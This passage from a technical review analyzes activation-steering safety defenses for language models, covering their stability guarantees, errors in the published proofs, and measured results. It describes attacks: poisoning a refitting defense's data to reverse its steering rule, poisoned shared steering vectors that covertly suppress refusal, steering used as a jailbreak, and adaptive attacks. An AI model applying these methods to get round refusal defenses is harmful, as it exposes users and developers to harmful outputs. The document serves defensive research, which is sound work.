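AlphaSteer uses about 16,000 prompts, more than the number of dimensions, but activations still vary very little along many directions. Its score depends only on the 60% of directions with the least benign activity, about 2,458 dimensions. The 2,000 malicious prompts can span at most 2,000 of these dimensions, and the penalty on large matrices sets the weight of the rest to zero.

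Having many examples does not help if two features always occur together. Suppose every harmful prompt in the fitting data is bluntly worded, with features (1, 1) for content and wording, and every harmless one is mildly worded, with features (−1, −1). If only content matters, the true weights are (2, 0), but a fit that starts from zero gives (1, 1), as in the first example. A harmful request in mild language has features (1, −1) and scores 0, halfway between the two groups' scores. Zhao and colleagues give much the same explanation for CAST's weakness against jailbreaks.

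This leads to the prediction that run-time attacks should succeed most easily when they move activations in directions in which the fitting data varied little. The prediction is wrong if attacks work just as well when they move activations only in directions in which the data varied widely.

A defense that refits itself on live traffic should be vulnerable in a second way, because the attacker can supply the data. AdaSteer's main line sets the steering strength from a prompt's position. In Llama, the line has a slope of −0.02 and an intercept of −1.2, and the strength is limited to between 0.08 and 0.22. If a version of AdaSteer refitted this line on the jailbreaks it caught, an attacker could send only jailbreaks at positions −69 and −71, where the original line gives strengths of 0.18 and 0.22. If the attacker found prompts at those positions that needed 0.22 and 0.18 instead, the new line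 would have a slope of +0.02 and an intercept of 1.6.

| Position | Strength before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|
| −45 (typical harmless prompt) | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| −69 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| −71 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| −75 (jailbreak far from refusal) | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Differences of 0.04 in the data have reversed the rule. It now pushes harmless prompts toward refusal at full strength and gives the most extreme jailbreaks less than half the steering they got before. The limits on strength do not prevent this, because every new value lies within them. AdaSteer's second coefficient would change the totals, and only experiments could establish whether an attacker can find such prompts. The arithmetic shows only that a narrow range of data constrains the fit very little. A developer could test a real self-updating defense for this weakness by sending the same jailbreak to a fresh copy and to one that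 has just processed a long run of narrowly chosen traffic.

### Poisoned steering data

The second prediction is that attackers who can change a small part of the fitting data before deployment should be able to turn a steering vector toward a direction of their choice. The vector would still work normally on the inputs that developers usually test.

Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*. Hobbyists and researchers already share steering vectors and the texts used to compute them. In the study, the attacker publishes texts for a harmless purpose, such as making a model answer in Spanish, along with the resulting vector and a recommended strength. The attacker has the model's weights and has altered the texts so that the vector also suppresses refusal. Recomputing the vector confirms that it came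 from the published texts but does not reveal that the texts were altered.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using vectors for the same four harmless purposes in each: Spanish, French, lowercase text and bold text. They built each vector from 20 pairs of texts, in which the attacker changed about 120 tokens, or 4% to 6% of the total. Most of the changes look like ordinary paraphrase. A language model that screened the altered texts for signs of harm or tampering flagged 17 out of 960.

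With the altered vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. With the clean vectors at the same strength, they complied with less than 11% in seven of the eight cases and 25% in the eighth. The altered vectors raised compliance by 19 to 51 percentage points over the clean ones.

The vectors largely kept their advertised effect. In six cases, the share of harmless requests that got the promised format or language changed by at most 7 percentage points, and in the other two it rose by 8 and 11. The lowercase vector for Gemma is a poor example of stealth because even the clean version worked only 14% of the time, and a careful user would have rejected it.

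Small edits are enough, as a short calculation shows. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the direction that suppresses refusal, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10. In the most successful case, the edits raised the similarity from about 0 to 0.48. Adding a component along that direction 0.55 times as long as the original vector would produce this increase without changing the rest of the vector. Since the vector is the difference between two averages of 20 activations each, each of the 40 texts would need to shift its activation by only about 0.27 times the vector's length.

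The results fit the prediction well. Tests on harmless requests did not reveal the added component because there were no refusals for it to suppress. But Aidakhmetov and colleagues targeted only one direction, so their results do not show whether directions along which the data vary little are easier to corrupt than others. The attacker also chose the steering strength, and the attack might succeed less often if the user set it independently.

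The researchers also found an effective repair. If r is a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction, the user replaces v by

v − (v·r)r

which removes the part of the vector that affects refusal. On average this recovered about 82% of the gap in attack success between the altered and clean vectors, and it changed the advertised effect by at most 9 points. It also held up in a limited test against an attacker who knew about this kind of check. Aidakhmetov and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama's lowercase vector while keeping its similarity to the refusal-suppressing direction below 0.10. The attack success rate was 5.7%, compared with 55% for the unrestricted attack and 4.3% for the clean vector.

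The repair would not work for a safety defense that steers toward refusal, because removing the refusal component would remove the defense. A developer could instead compare the vector with one computed from trusted prompts, but a developer with enough trusted prompts to do that could build the defense from them.

The study tested constant vectors whose declared purposes had nothing to do with safety, so applying its results to input-dependent defenses requires extrapolating on both counts. However, the averaging works the same way, and some input-dependent defenses use even less data. For example, AdaSteer's directions for Gemma 2 9B rely on just five harmful prompts that the model answered.

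An input-dependent defense gives the attacker a second target, the rule that sets the steering strength. By altering the training data, an attacker could leave the steering vector intact but make the rule apply no steering to one kind of harmful request. The failure would appear only in tests that included that kind of request.

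## Stability from layer to layer

A steering vector, clean or poisoned, changes the activations at one layer, and every later layer stretches, shrinks or rotates that change. Two steering methods have mathematical guarantees about this process. PID Steering, by Nguyen and colleagues, computes its changes from the errors at successive layers. Activation-LQR (A-LQR), by Skifstad and colleagues, uses a linear model of each layer to plan ahead. Both guarantees cover a single pass through the layers.

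### The error equation

Suppose prompts come in pairs. One prompt in pair i already produces the desired behavior and has activations xᵢ⁺(k) at layer k, while the other does not and has activations xᵢ⁻(k). The error of the pair is eᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻. Steering adds the same push u(k) to the undesired activation in every pair, just before layer k:

xᵢ⁻(k+1) = f_k(xᵢ⁻(k) + u(k))

For small changes around xᵢ⁺, the layer acts roughly like a matrix Aᵢ(k), its Jacobian, whose entries give the change in each output number per unit change in each input number. The steered activation differs from xᵢ⁺ by u − eᵢ, so after the layer the error is

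eᵢ(k+1) ≈ Aᵢ(k)(eᵢ(k) − u(k))

Averaging over all pairs gives the equation that Nguyen and colleagues use:

e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

Here e and A are averages, and w appears because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose one pair has Jacobian 1.5 and error 1.2, and another has Jacobian 0.5 and error 0.8. Both averages are 1, but the average of the products is 1.1, so w = 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues also include the error of the linear approximation in w.

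The term w acts as a disturbance, but it comes from differences among the developer's fitting prompts and from the curvature of the layers, rather than from anyone outside the system.

### Proportional steering

A proportional controller sets u = K_p·e, which turns the equation into

e(k+1) = A(1 − K_p)e(k) + w

With A = 1 and w = 0.1, the error settles at 0.1/K_p if it settles at all.

| Gain K_p | Each layer multiplies deviations by | Result |
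|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | error settles at 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | error settles at 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | error is 0.1 from the next layer on |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | deviations change sign at every layer and grow 237-fold over 30 layers |

Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if no layer stretches any vector by more than a factor of M, the average error stays bounded for every gain between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M. Their published stability ranges imply that M is about 4.3 for Gemma 2 9B, which limits the gain to between 0.77 and 1.23, and about 7.4 for Gemma 2 2B, which limits it to between 0.86 and 1.14. Under this theorem, a gain of 1 is always stable because it cancels the whole average error at each layer and leaves only w.

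### Integral and derivative terms

The leftover error is the same steady-state error that a proportional cruise control has. The standard remedy is an integral term, which adds up past errors:

u(k) = K_p·e(k) + K_i·s(k), where s(k) = e(0) + … + e(k−1)

As long as the error is positive, the sum grows, and so does the push. The sum can stop changing only when the error is zero, and by then K_i·s has reached 0.1 and cancels w exactly.

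The integral term can make the error overshoot zero. With K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the error passes zero at the fourth layer, reaches −0.16 at the seventh and then returns toward zero. It overshoots because the accumulated sum of errors is nearly twice the value needed by the time the error reaches zero, and only negative errors can reduce the sum. With K_i = 0.6, the oscillation grows by about 5% per layer.

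A derivative term, K_d(e(k) − e(k−1)), reduces the push when the error is already falling. With K_i = 0.6, a derivative gain of 0.3 makes the oscillation shrink by about 2% per layer instead of growing. But in the gentler example with K_i = 0.1, a derivative gain of 0.2 increases the overshoot slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17, because the error falls more slowly and the summed error has more time to build up.

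Two kinds of error remain even with an integral term. First, a push affects the next layer's error only through A, so it cannot cancel any part of the disturbance w that lies in a direction A never produces. Nguyen and colleagues call this the unmatched part of w. Second, the integral term lags when the required correction changes. If w rises by 0.01 at every layer, an integral gain of 0.1 leaves a constant error of 0.1. Because layers differ, real models probably always have this second kind of error.

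### A gap in the proof

For the integral controller, Nguyen and colleagues state that the loop is stable if

q + Mh < 1

where q is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply the error under proportional control alone, and h is the size of the integral gain. The condition gives the right answer in the examples above: with q = 0.5 and M = 1, it allows K_i = 0.1 and rules out K_i = 0.6.

The published proof, however, contains a sign error. It bounds the sizes of the error and the sum by a simpler system whose growth factors λ satisfy

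(λ − q)(λ − 1) − Mh = 0

The paper gives the constant term as q + Mh, but multiplying out gives q − Mh. With the correct sign, one of the growth factors is above 1 for every nonzero integral gain, so the argument does not establish stability for any of them. The underlying problem is that the proof uses only the sizes of terms. An integral term is useful because it opposes the error, but a bound on size must allow for the possibility that it adds to the error.

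If A is a constant positive number and the integral gain is positive, the condition guarantees stability. The guarantee can fail when a layer reverses the error. With A = −0.5, K_p = 0 and K_i = 0.1, q + Mh is 0.55, which satisfies the condition, but the error eventually grows by about 3% per layer. Reversal seems unlikely along the steering direction, since Nguyen and colleagues note that without steering the average errors at different layers point in broadly similar directions. But their theorem covers all directions and layers that vary, and they have no valid proof for that general case. Their theorem about the full PID controller starts from a stable integral loop, so it has the same gap.

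### Measured instability

The experiments fit the theory better than the proof does. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the component of the average error along its original direction in Qwen 2.5 3B and in a randomly initialized 150-layer network. Under proportional control, this component leveled off above zero. Adding an integral term made it dip well below zero before recovering, and adding a derivative term as well made the dip much smaller.

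They also varied the three gains on Gemma 2 9B, using steering to suppress refusal. Integral gains between 0.05 and 0.10 worked best. Higher integral gains made the results worse when the proportional gain was small, but adding a derivative gain of 0.01 to 0.05 repaired most of the damage. A feedback loop near its stability limit would be expected to behave this way, and the repair by derivative action makes oscillation a more likely cause than excessively strong steering. However, the only repair they quantify is small. At the integral gain that should converge fastest, adding a derivative gain of 0.01 raised the success rate from 76.6% to 78.5%, or about two of the roughly 100 test prompts.

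### An average error and an individual prompt

Skifstad and colleagues object that PID Steering is effectively open-loop. In the error equation, suppose A = 1 at every layer, w = 0, and the fitting prompts start with an average error of 1. With a gain of 1, the controller computes a push of 1 for the first layer and zero for the others, because the first push removes the average error. If a new prompt starts with an error of 3, the stored push reduces it to 2, and it stays at 2 through the remaining layers. A controller that measured the new prompt's error would have removed all of it.

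More generally, if d is the difference between a new prompt's error and the average error, and all prompts have the same Jacobians, then

d(k+1) = A(k)d(k)

The gains do not appear in this equation, so tuning them does not change how far an unusual prompt deviates from the average. The stability theorem therefore applies to the fitting set and does not guarantee stability for a jailbreak, which is by design an unusual prompt.

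### Planning through the layers

A-LQR adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a method from around 1960 that chooses pushes by weighing the cost of errors against the cost of the pushes themselves. Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobian A_k of each layer at the average activations of prompts that show the desired behavior. They then look for the pushes that minimize

the sum over layers of (Q × error² + R × push²)

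where Q and R are weights that the developer chooses. The solution comes from the Riccati recursion, which starts at the last layer and works backward. If the error is a single number and the push is added after each layer, as in A-LQR, the recursion is

K_k = A_k·S_{k+1}/(S_{k+1} + R)

S_k = Q + A_k²·S_{k+1}·R/(S_{k+1} + R)

S_k is the total penalty that a unit of error at layer k will cause from there to the end. With every A, Q and R equal to 1, the gains are 0.5 at the last step, 0.6 at the one before and 0.618 well before the end. If the penalty on pushes were 12 times as large, the gain would fall to 0.25. If every layer doubled the error, the gain would rise to 1.62, because an uncorrected error would add a much larger penalty later. PID Steering uses the same gains at every layer, so they do not account for an error's later effects in this way.

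In a real model the gain is a matrix, so the push K_k·v_k can point in a different direction from the steering direction v_k. The live error signal is β*_k − v_k·z_k. The target β*_k is λ times the distance between the two groups' average activations at layer k, and λ is the same for every layer.

The method needs more memory and time than adding a vector. For Llama 3 8B, the gain matrices take up 2 GB, and generation slows from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

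### The tracking bound

Let δ(k) be the distance between the activations and the planned path at layer k. Skifstad and colleagues prove that

δ(k) ≤ |Φ(k,1)|·δ(1) + Σ |Φ(k,i+1)|·(ε_i + ½L_i·δ(i)²)

where the sum runs over the layers i before k. The bound has four ingredients:

- Φ(k,i) is the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k−1. Its size shows how much of an error at layer i is left at layer k.
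- δ(1) is the distance at the start, which depends on the prompt.
- ε_i is the mismatch in the plan itself. The planned path consists of averages, and a layer does not turn one average exactly into the next.
- L_i measures the curvature of layer i. The linear model's error grows with the square of the distance from the path.

The squared term makes the guarantee local. Suppose each layer keeps 60% of the error, ε is 0.1 and L is 0.2. The bound then evolves as

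new δ = 0.6δ + 0.1 + 0.1δ²

The distance shrinks toward 0.27 if it starts at 3, but grows to 22 within five layers if it starts at 5. The threshold is about 3.7, and a controller with these constants has no useful guarantee for a prompt that starts beyond it.

Skifstad and colleagues checked the bound on Gemma 2 2B with 10 runs, and it held at every layer. They estimated each L_i as the largest value in a sample of N prompts. If a new prompt is drawn in the same way, its value exceeds that estimate with a probability of about 1/(N + 1). The estimate is therefore reasonable for ordinary traffic, but this reasoning does not cover attackers, who do not draw prompts at random.

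The bound also describes a slightly different controller from the one that steers the model. The theorem assumes feedback on the whole deviation from the planned path, and the check on Gemma used such feedback, but the steering rule uses only the component along v_k. Suppose an activation is 1 unit off the path in a direction perpendicular to v, and each layer turns a fifth of that deviation toward v. With a gain of 0.6 along v, the component along v settles 0.33 away from its target and the perpendicular deviation remains, whereas full feedback would remove both errors.

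A second result bounds the error in the reading v_k·z_k, but its proof assumes that the readings along the planned path equal the target readings. The path is an average over prompts and the target is a multiple of the distance between two averages, so the path's readings generally differ from the target readings.

### What real layers do

Skifstad and colleagues justify reusing A-LQR's gains on the grounds that Jacobians are similar across prompts. They compared 50 Jacobians per layer in pairs, using a score that generalizes the one *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) uses to compare Jacobians across layers and tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle. Even for prompts on a single topic, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers.

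AlphaSteer and several CAST configurations apply their pushes in the middle layers, so the linear model is least reliable in a region that matters for refusal. The score can also overstate how similar two Jacobians are, because it compares the directions in which a layer's output moves most but not the input directions that cause the movement. Two Jacobians could score 1 and still respond to the same push in completely different ways.

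*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes exact Jacobians for three models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. At every layer, about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian come in complex pairs, so the layer rotates activations as well as stretching them. The A = 1 example leaves out this rotation, which partly turns an error along the refusal direction at one layer into an error in other directions at the next.

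In Llama's first five layers, the most responsive direction stretches about a million times as much as the least responsive one. A disturbance in the least responsive direction may count as matched in theory, but canceling it could take an impossibly large steering input. In the middle layers, the ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000, and 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues correspond to growth.

Eigenvalues alone do not determine how the whole stack behaves. In the earlier example, each layer shrank both components of an error, but the total still grew. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this effect by keeping each Jacobian's eigenvalues and deleting the part that feeds one component into another. In the unmodified Llama, changes at the first layer reach the output through only about 7 effective directions out of 4,096. Deleting that part of each Jacobian raised the number to 45. A developer who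 checks stability using only each layer's eigenvalues could therefore approve a stack that greatly amplifies some errors.

Using the largest possible stretch at each layer avoids that mistake but gives numbers too large to be useful. A factor of 7.4, repeated over 20 layers, comes to more than 10¹⁷. Actual models stretch changes far less. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines training checkpoints of the Pythia models and finds that training makes single layers more sensitive but makes the directions that consecutive layers stretch less aligned, so the whole stack stretches changes only moderately. Fernando and Guitchounts likewise found close to chance-level overlap between the directions one layer writes most strongly and those the next layer reads most strongly. They measured this on ordinary text, so an attacker might still be able to find a prompt that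 aligns the directions.

### Toxicity and its cost in fluency

Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR mainly on preventing toxic continuations. The table compares A-LQR with the live PID controller they built, which tracks the same targets. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a sharp rise suggests that the text has become less fluent.

| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, A-LQR | Toxic, live PID | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, A-LQR | Perplexity, live PID |
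|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.4% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 192 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% | 0.18% | 0.80% | 9.0 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.4% | 0.12% | 0.66% | 9.0 | 22.4 | 376 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3% | 0.12% | 0.60% | 8.3 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6% | 1.12% | 2.32% | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

A-LQR left fewer toxic continuations than live PID in four of the five models and tied in the fifth. The larger models lost little fluency, but perplexity in Qwen 2.5 3B more than doubled, and Skifstad and colleagues cannot explain why. Steering can also weaken other abilities, as when they steered Qwen 2.5 14B toward truthful answers and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 79% to 72%.

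It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from planning. A separate test on highly toxic prompts compared the two controllers at different values of the target λ. Live PID removed more toxicity than A-LQR at the same λ, but in most models its text became incoherent at λ = 2, while A-LQR's remained mostly coherent up to 2.5. But in Gemma 2 2B, live PID at λ = 1.5 produced less toxicity than A-LQR did at any setting (0.4% against at least 1.0%), and its text was slightly more varied than A-LQR's at its least toxic setting. For that model, a simpler controller with a milder target would have done as well.

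The evidence for the integral and derivative terms in the precomputed version is even weaker. Nguyen and colleagues report 0.51% toxic continuations in Gemma 2 2B and 0.72% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.68% and 1.21% for a proportional method called Mean-AcT. Those gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. Skifstad and colleagues tested PID Steering and Mean-AcT on six models, and PID Steering had lower toxicity on only two, by at most 0.12 percentage points. On two of the other four, Mean-AcT had perplexities above 20, so its lower toxicity there may be partly due to damaged text.

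### The guarantees under attack

Both sets of guarantees assume bounded disturbances. This assumption holds trivially for a language model, which accepts only finitely many prompts of limited length, but neither group measures how large the disturbances can be. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), which analyzes feedback from token to token, is more explicit about such limits and describes its stability condition as a certificate for a linear approximation, not a worst-case guarantee.

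A-LQR's linear model also covers only the final token's activation and treats everything that attention brings in from earlier tokens as part of the layer. Those earlier tokens are the prompt, so an attacker who rewrites the prompt changes how the layers behave, and therefore changes the Jacobians, the mismatch and the curvature that the bound depends on.

Both groups report jailbreaking experiments that use steering as the attack, pushing the model away from refusal and counting harmful answers as successes. With PID Steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 93.3% with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. Nguyen and colleagues list "jailbreak prevention" among the method's strengths in their conclusion, but the experiments measure what someone who can edit activations can achieve and do not test PID Steering as a defense.

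A-LQR's version of the experiment shows that steering can control the reading without controlling the model's behavior. In Gemma 2 9B, steering the final token reduced explicit refusals from 100% to zero, but the model gave a harmful answer only 14% of the time. The other responses were what Skifstad and colleagues call "benign non-refusal", where the model neither refuses nor does what the prompt asks. Steering every token position instead raised the attack success rate to 77%. A defense that steers toward refusal could likewise hold the reading at its target without making the model refuse.

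Neither group tests an attacker who chooses prompts to defeat the controller, and neither reports a defense success rate. The closest test is in an appendix by Skifstad and colleagues, who checked tracking on jailbreak-style prompts and on Japanese prompts that had to follow a path planned for computer code. The bound became looser because the linear model was less accurate, but the actual tracking stayed stable. This is encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, but the prompts were fixed in advance. An attacker with the model's weights could search for prompts that start far from the planned path or pass through the most strongly curved parts of the layers.

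## Stability over a long answer or conversation

A-LQR's bound stops at the last layer, but steering can also change the next token, which influences the activations that the defense measures next. Nguyen and colleagues track errors from layer to layer, but in this feedback loop errors pass through the text, possibly for thousands of steps.

### The loop through the text

*Right Token, Right Time* describes the loop with one equation. If s(t) is how well token t's activation aligns with the desired behavior, in standard deviations, then

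s(t+1) = φ·s(t) + (1 − φ)·s₀ + g·m(t) + noise

Here φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, and s₀ is the level the alignment settles to without steering. The switch m(t) is 1 if the software steers token t and 0 otherwise, and g is the effect of steering one token on the next reading.

The paper's controller, CLABS, steers each token with a probability that depends on the error e, the target alignment minus the current reading:

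p = p₀ + 1.0e + 0.2ē

The software limits p to between 0 and 1, and ē is a running average of the error over roughly the last five tokens. With these gains, the published stability condition reduces to g ≤ φ. When this condition holds, the average error settles at a nonzero value and its variance stays bounded. Some error remains because old errors fade from ē, whereas a true integral term accumulates them. With φ = 0.8 and g = 0.4, adding ē removes only about 12% of the error that the proportional term leaves.

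The proof assumes that p never reaches its limits, which is doubtful with these gains. An error of one standard deviation changes p by 1, its entire range. If the readings followed a normal distribution with their calibrated spread, at most about 38% of them would keep p between its limits. For the other readings, CLABS would act as a simple switch.

Treating g as a constant also ignores how much the effect varies from push to push. As with ASTRA, a push changes later readings only by changing which words the model writes. Many pushes will leave the next word unchanged, and a few will change the course of the answer.

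### Deciding once or at every token

CAST and AdaSteer have no such loop because they decide how to steer based on the prompt. *CounterSteer* (2026), a defense against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, also avoids the loop because it steers only while the model reads those results. Generation ran at 13.52 tokens per second with and without CounterSteer. But none of these defenses can respond if an answer turns harmful halfway through.

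*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) adds a second check that reads the response and can halt it. A halt can happen only once per answer, so this check cannot repeatedly switch on and off within an answer.

Activation capping acts on every token, including those in the prompt, while ASTRA, CLABS and BarrierSteer (described below) act only on generated tokens. These three leave the model's processing of the prompt unchanged, so a jailbreak in the prompt still influences each generated token through attention, and the defense has to counter it each time.

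Steering every generated token can degrade a model's output on ordinary instructions. In *Right Token, Right Time*, steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token raised perplexity on such instructions from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering about half the tokens raised it to 30.2 when they were chosen at random and to 23.9 when CLABS chose them. When the target was fearful or sad text, CLABS achieved about 90% of the effect of full steering while steering a moderate share of the tokens. None of these experiments tested resistance to jailbreaks.

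### Switching back and forth

A threshold can make the loop switch constantly. Take φ = 0.8 and g = 0.4 again, with a resting level of −1, and leave out the noise:

new s = 0.8s − 0.2 + 0.4m

Without steering, the reading s falls toward −1, and with steering it rises toward 1. If the software steers whenever s is at or below 0, a reading that starts at 0.1 goes to −0.12, 0.10, −0.12, 0.11 and so on. The steering turns on or off at every token, which engineers call chattering.

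The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching on and off. If steering starts below −0.3 and stops above 0.3, it stays on for four tokens and off for four, but the reading swings between about −0.42 and 0.42 instead of −0.11 and 0.11. *Primary frequency regulation in power grids with on-off loads* (2019) uses hysteresis to rule out chattering in appliances that switch on and off to stabilize a grid. In a charging-station converter, the switching frequency is inversely proportional to the width of the band between the thresholds (*Robust Switching Control of DC-DC Boost Converter for EV Charging Stations*, 2022).

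Chattering is a nuisance, but switching can also cause true instability. Suppose an error has two parts, p and q, and the system has two modes:

- Mode 1: new p = 2q, new q = 0
- Mode 2: new p = 0, new q = 2p

Either mode alone removes any error within two steps. But if the system starts at p = 0 and q = 1 and alternates between the modes, the error grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16, because each mode amplifies the error left by the other. Requiring the system to stay in each mode for at least two steps removes the error. This minimum is called the dwell time. Liberzon and Morse's 1999 survey of switched systems gives the general result that switching among stable linear modes keeps the system stable if the dwell time is long enough. For a safety defense, it would make sense to delay only the switch-off, so that steering can still start at once.

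A defense that turns a fixed push on and off should avoid this second problem, at least in a linear model, because the push doesn't change how an existing error evolves. Switching it only adds a bounded disturbance. Capping does affect existing errors, since it erases deviations along its axis when the activation is below the floor and leaves them alone above it, which creates two distinct modes.

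Nobody seems to have reported chattering or switching instability in a steered language model. The closest thing to a test is the random steering in *Right Token, Right Time*. With each token steered at random with probability one half, steering switched on or off at about half of all tokens, but the text was more fluent than with constant steering.

### A learned safety boundary

BarrierSteer varies the direction of the steering as well as its strength. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train four small neural networks to separate safe from unsafe activations at layer 20. They merge the four scores into one function B(h) that is never higher than the lowest score, so B(h) ≥ 0 means all four networks classify the activation as safe. B(h) serves as a control barrier function, an engineering tool for keeping robots and vehicles inside a safe region.

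Let u be the movement from the previous token's activation to the current one, h, and let ∇B be the direction in which B rises fastest. The barrier condition is

∇B(h)·u + αB(h) ≥ 0

Inside the safe region, B may fall, but only slowly near the boundary. Outside, it must rise, and α sets how fast. When B(h) is negative, the software finds the smallest change to u that satisfies the condition:

u* = u + max(0, −∇B·u − αB) · ∇B/|∇B|²

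It then replaces h by the previous activation plus u*.

For a one-dimensional example, let B(h) = h and α = 0.1. If the activation moves from 0.5 to −1, the condition requires a movement of at least +0.1, so the software puts the activation at 0.6, which is safe. If the activation moves from −2 to −1, the movement of +1 satisfies the condition, so the software leaves the activation at −1, which is unsafe.

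The second case shows a flaw in the theorem that accompanies the method. According to the theorem, each correction shrinks a violation by a factor of at least e^(−α), but here the violation stays at 1. In the proof the movement starts from h, while in the software it starts from the previous token. Even at the theorem's rate, a violation that persisted from token to token would take about 7 tokens to halve with α = 0.1, and 69 with α = 0.01.

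The measured results are better than one might expect from this gap. The static column below shows the average result across nine standard attacks, and the adaptive column shows the result for an attack optimized against the defended model.

| Model | Static attacks, undefended | Static attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
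| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The training data came from the same nine attacks, applied to other harmful requests, so the adaptive results are more informative. Those results depend heavily on α. Tran and colleagues say they used 0.01, but their detailed results show that the figures for every model except Qwen come from 0.1. For Gemma, 0.1 was the only one of seven settings with a clear benefit. The other six gave adaptive attack success rates of 64% to 73%, compared with 70% for the undefended model.

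Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most four percentage points. General knowledge scores barely changed, but Qwen's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 25% to 13%. Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The computed direction seems to matter more than the detection. When Tran and colleagues used the same networks only to trigger a fixed steering vector, static attacks on Gemma still succeeded 18% of the time.

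BarrierSteer's guarantee applies to the learned region of activation space, and Tran and colleagues state that it isn't a worst-case guarantee about text. If the networks give a harmful activation a positive score, BarrierSteer makes no correction. The later layers can also turn an activation inside the region into unsafe text. The training labels are somewhat imprecise too, because they count every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including an innocuous opening.

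### Drift over a conversation

Some conversations gradually lead a model away from its usual persona without any jailbreak. Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default end of the Assistant Axis in coding and writing help, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

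Drift suggests an error that builds up by itself, but most of it seems to come from the user. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. It explained only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. In control terms, the models mostly follow a changing input. (The loop can still run through the user, whose messages respond to the model's.)

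In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen3 32B play a broker in insider trading, and the model complied with several unethical requests. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

A model's position on the axis affects its safety but doesn't fully determine it. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first response was from the default persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. The role also mattered, because "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

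Capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and floor using results from these same tests, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

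The evidence on whole conversations comes from four case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed each conversation with capping on and the user's messages unchanged. The capped model stopped endorsing a user's delusions in one case, and in another it recognized signs of suicidal distress that the uncapped model had encouraged. However, a real user would have answered the capped model differently, perhaps by calming down or pushing harder, and the replays don't test how the conversation would then have gone.

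### Feedback compared with constant steering in robots

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares feedback with constant steering in a model that controls a robot arm, where the goal is to make the arm move higher or faster. Without steering, the arm completed 71% of its simulated tasks. Strong constant steering reduced this to 27% for height and 2% for speed. With a PID controller that measured the arm's actual height or speed, the arm completed 71% of tasks for height and 72.5% for speed.

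On these tasks, the PID controller preserved performance mainly because it had little effect on the arm. The arm's average speed over the four groups of tasks was 14.2 cm/s without steering and 14.3 with PID, against a target of 30. The weakest constant setting did just as well, with 14.4 cm/s and 72% success, so the results don't show a clear advantage for feedback.

A second set of tasks gives better evidence. A score for how high the arm moved and how long it stayed up rose from 39 to 47 with PID and to 48 with strong constant steering, but the success rate was 46% with PID and 12.5% with constant steering. Feedback therefore had nearly the same effect on the arm with much less loss of task success. However, a steering defense measures activations, which its own steering can distort, while the robot's controller measures a physical quantity that is not open to this error.

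### Why strong steering ruins text

Language models also produce repetitive or incoherent text when steered too strongly. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports steady shifts in behavior in five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, but warns that too much steering can cause this problem. In *Right Token, Right Time*, steering every token raised a measure of repeated phrases from 0.01 to 0.09 and reduced the variety of word pairs by a quarter.

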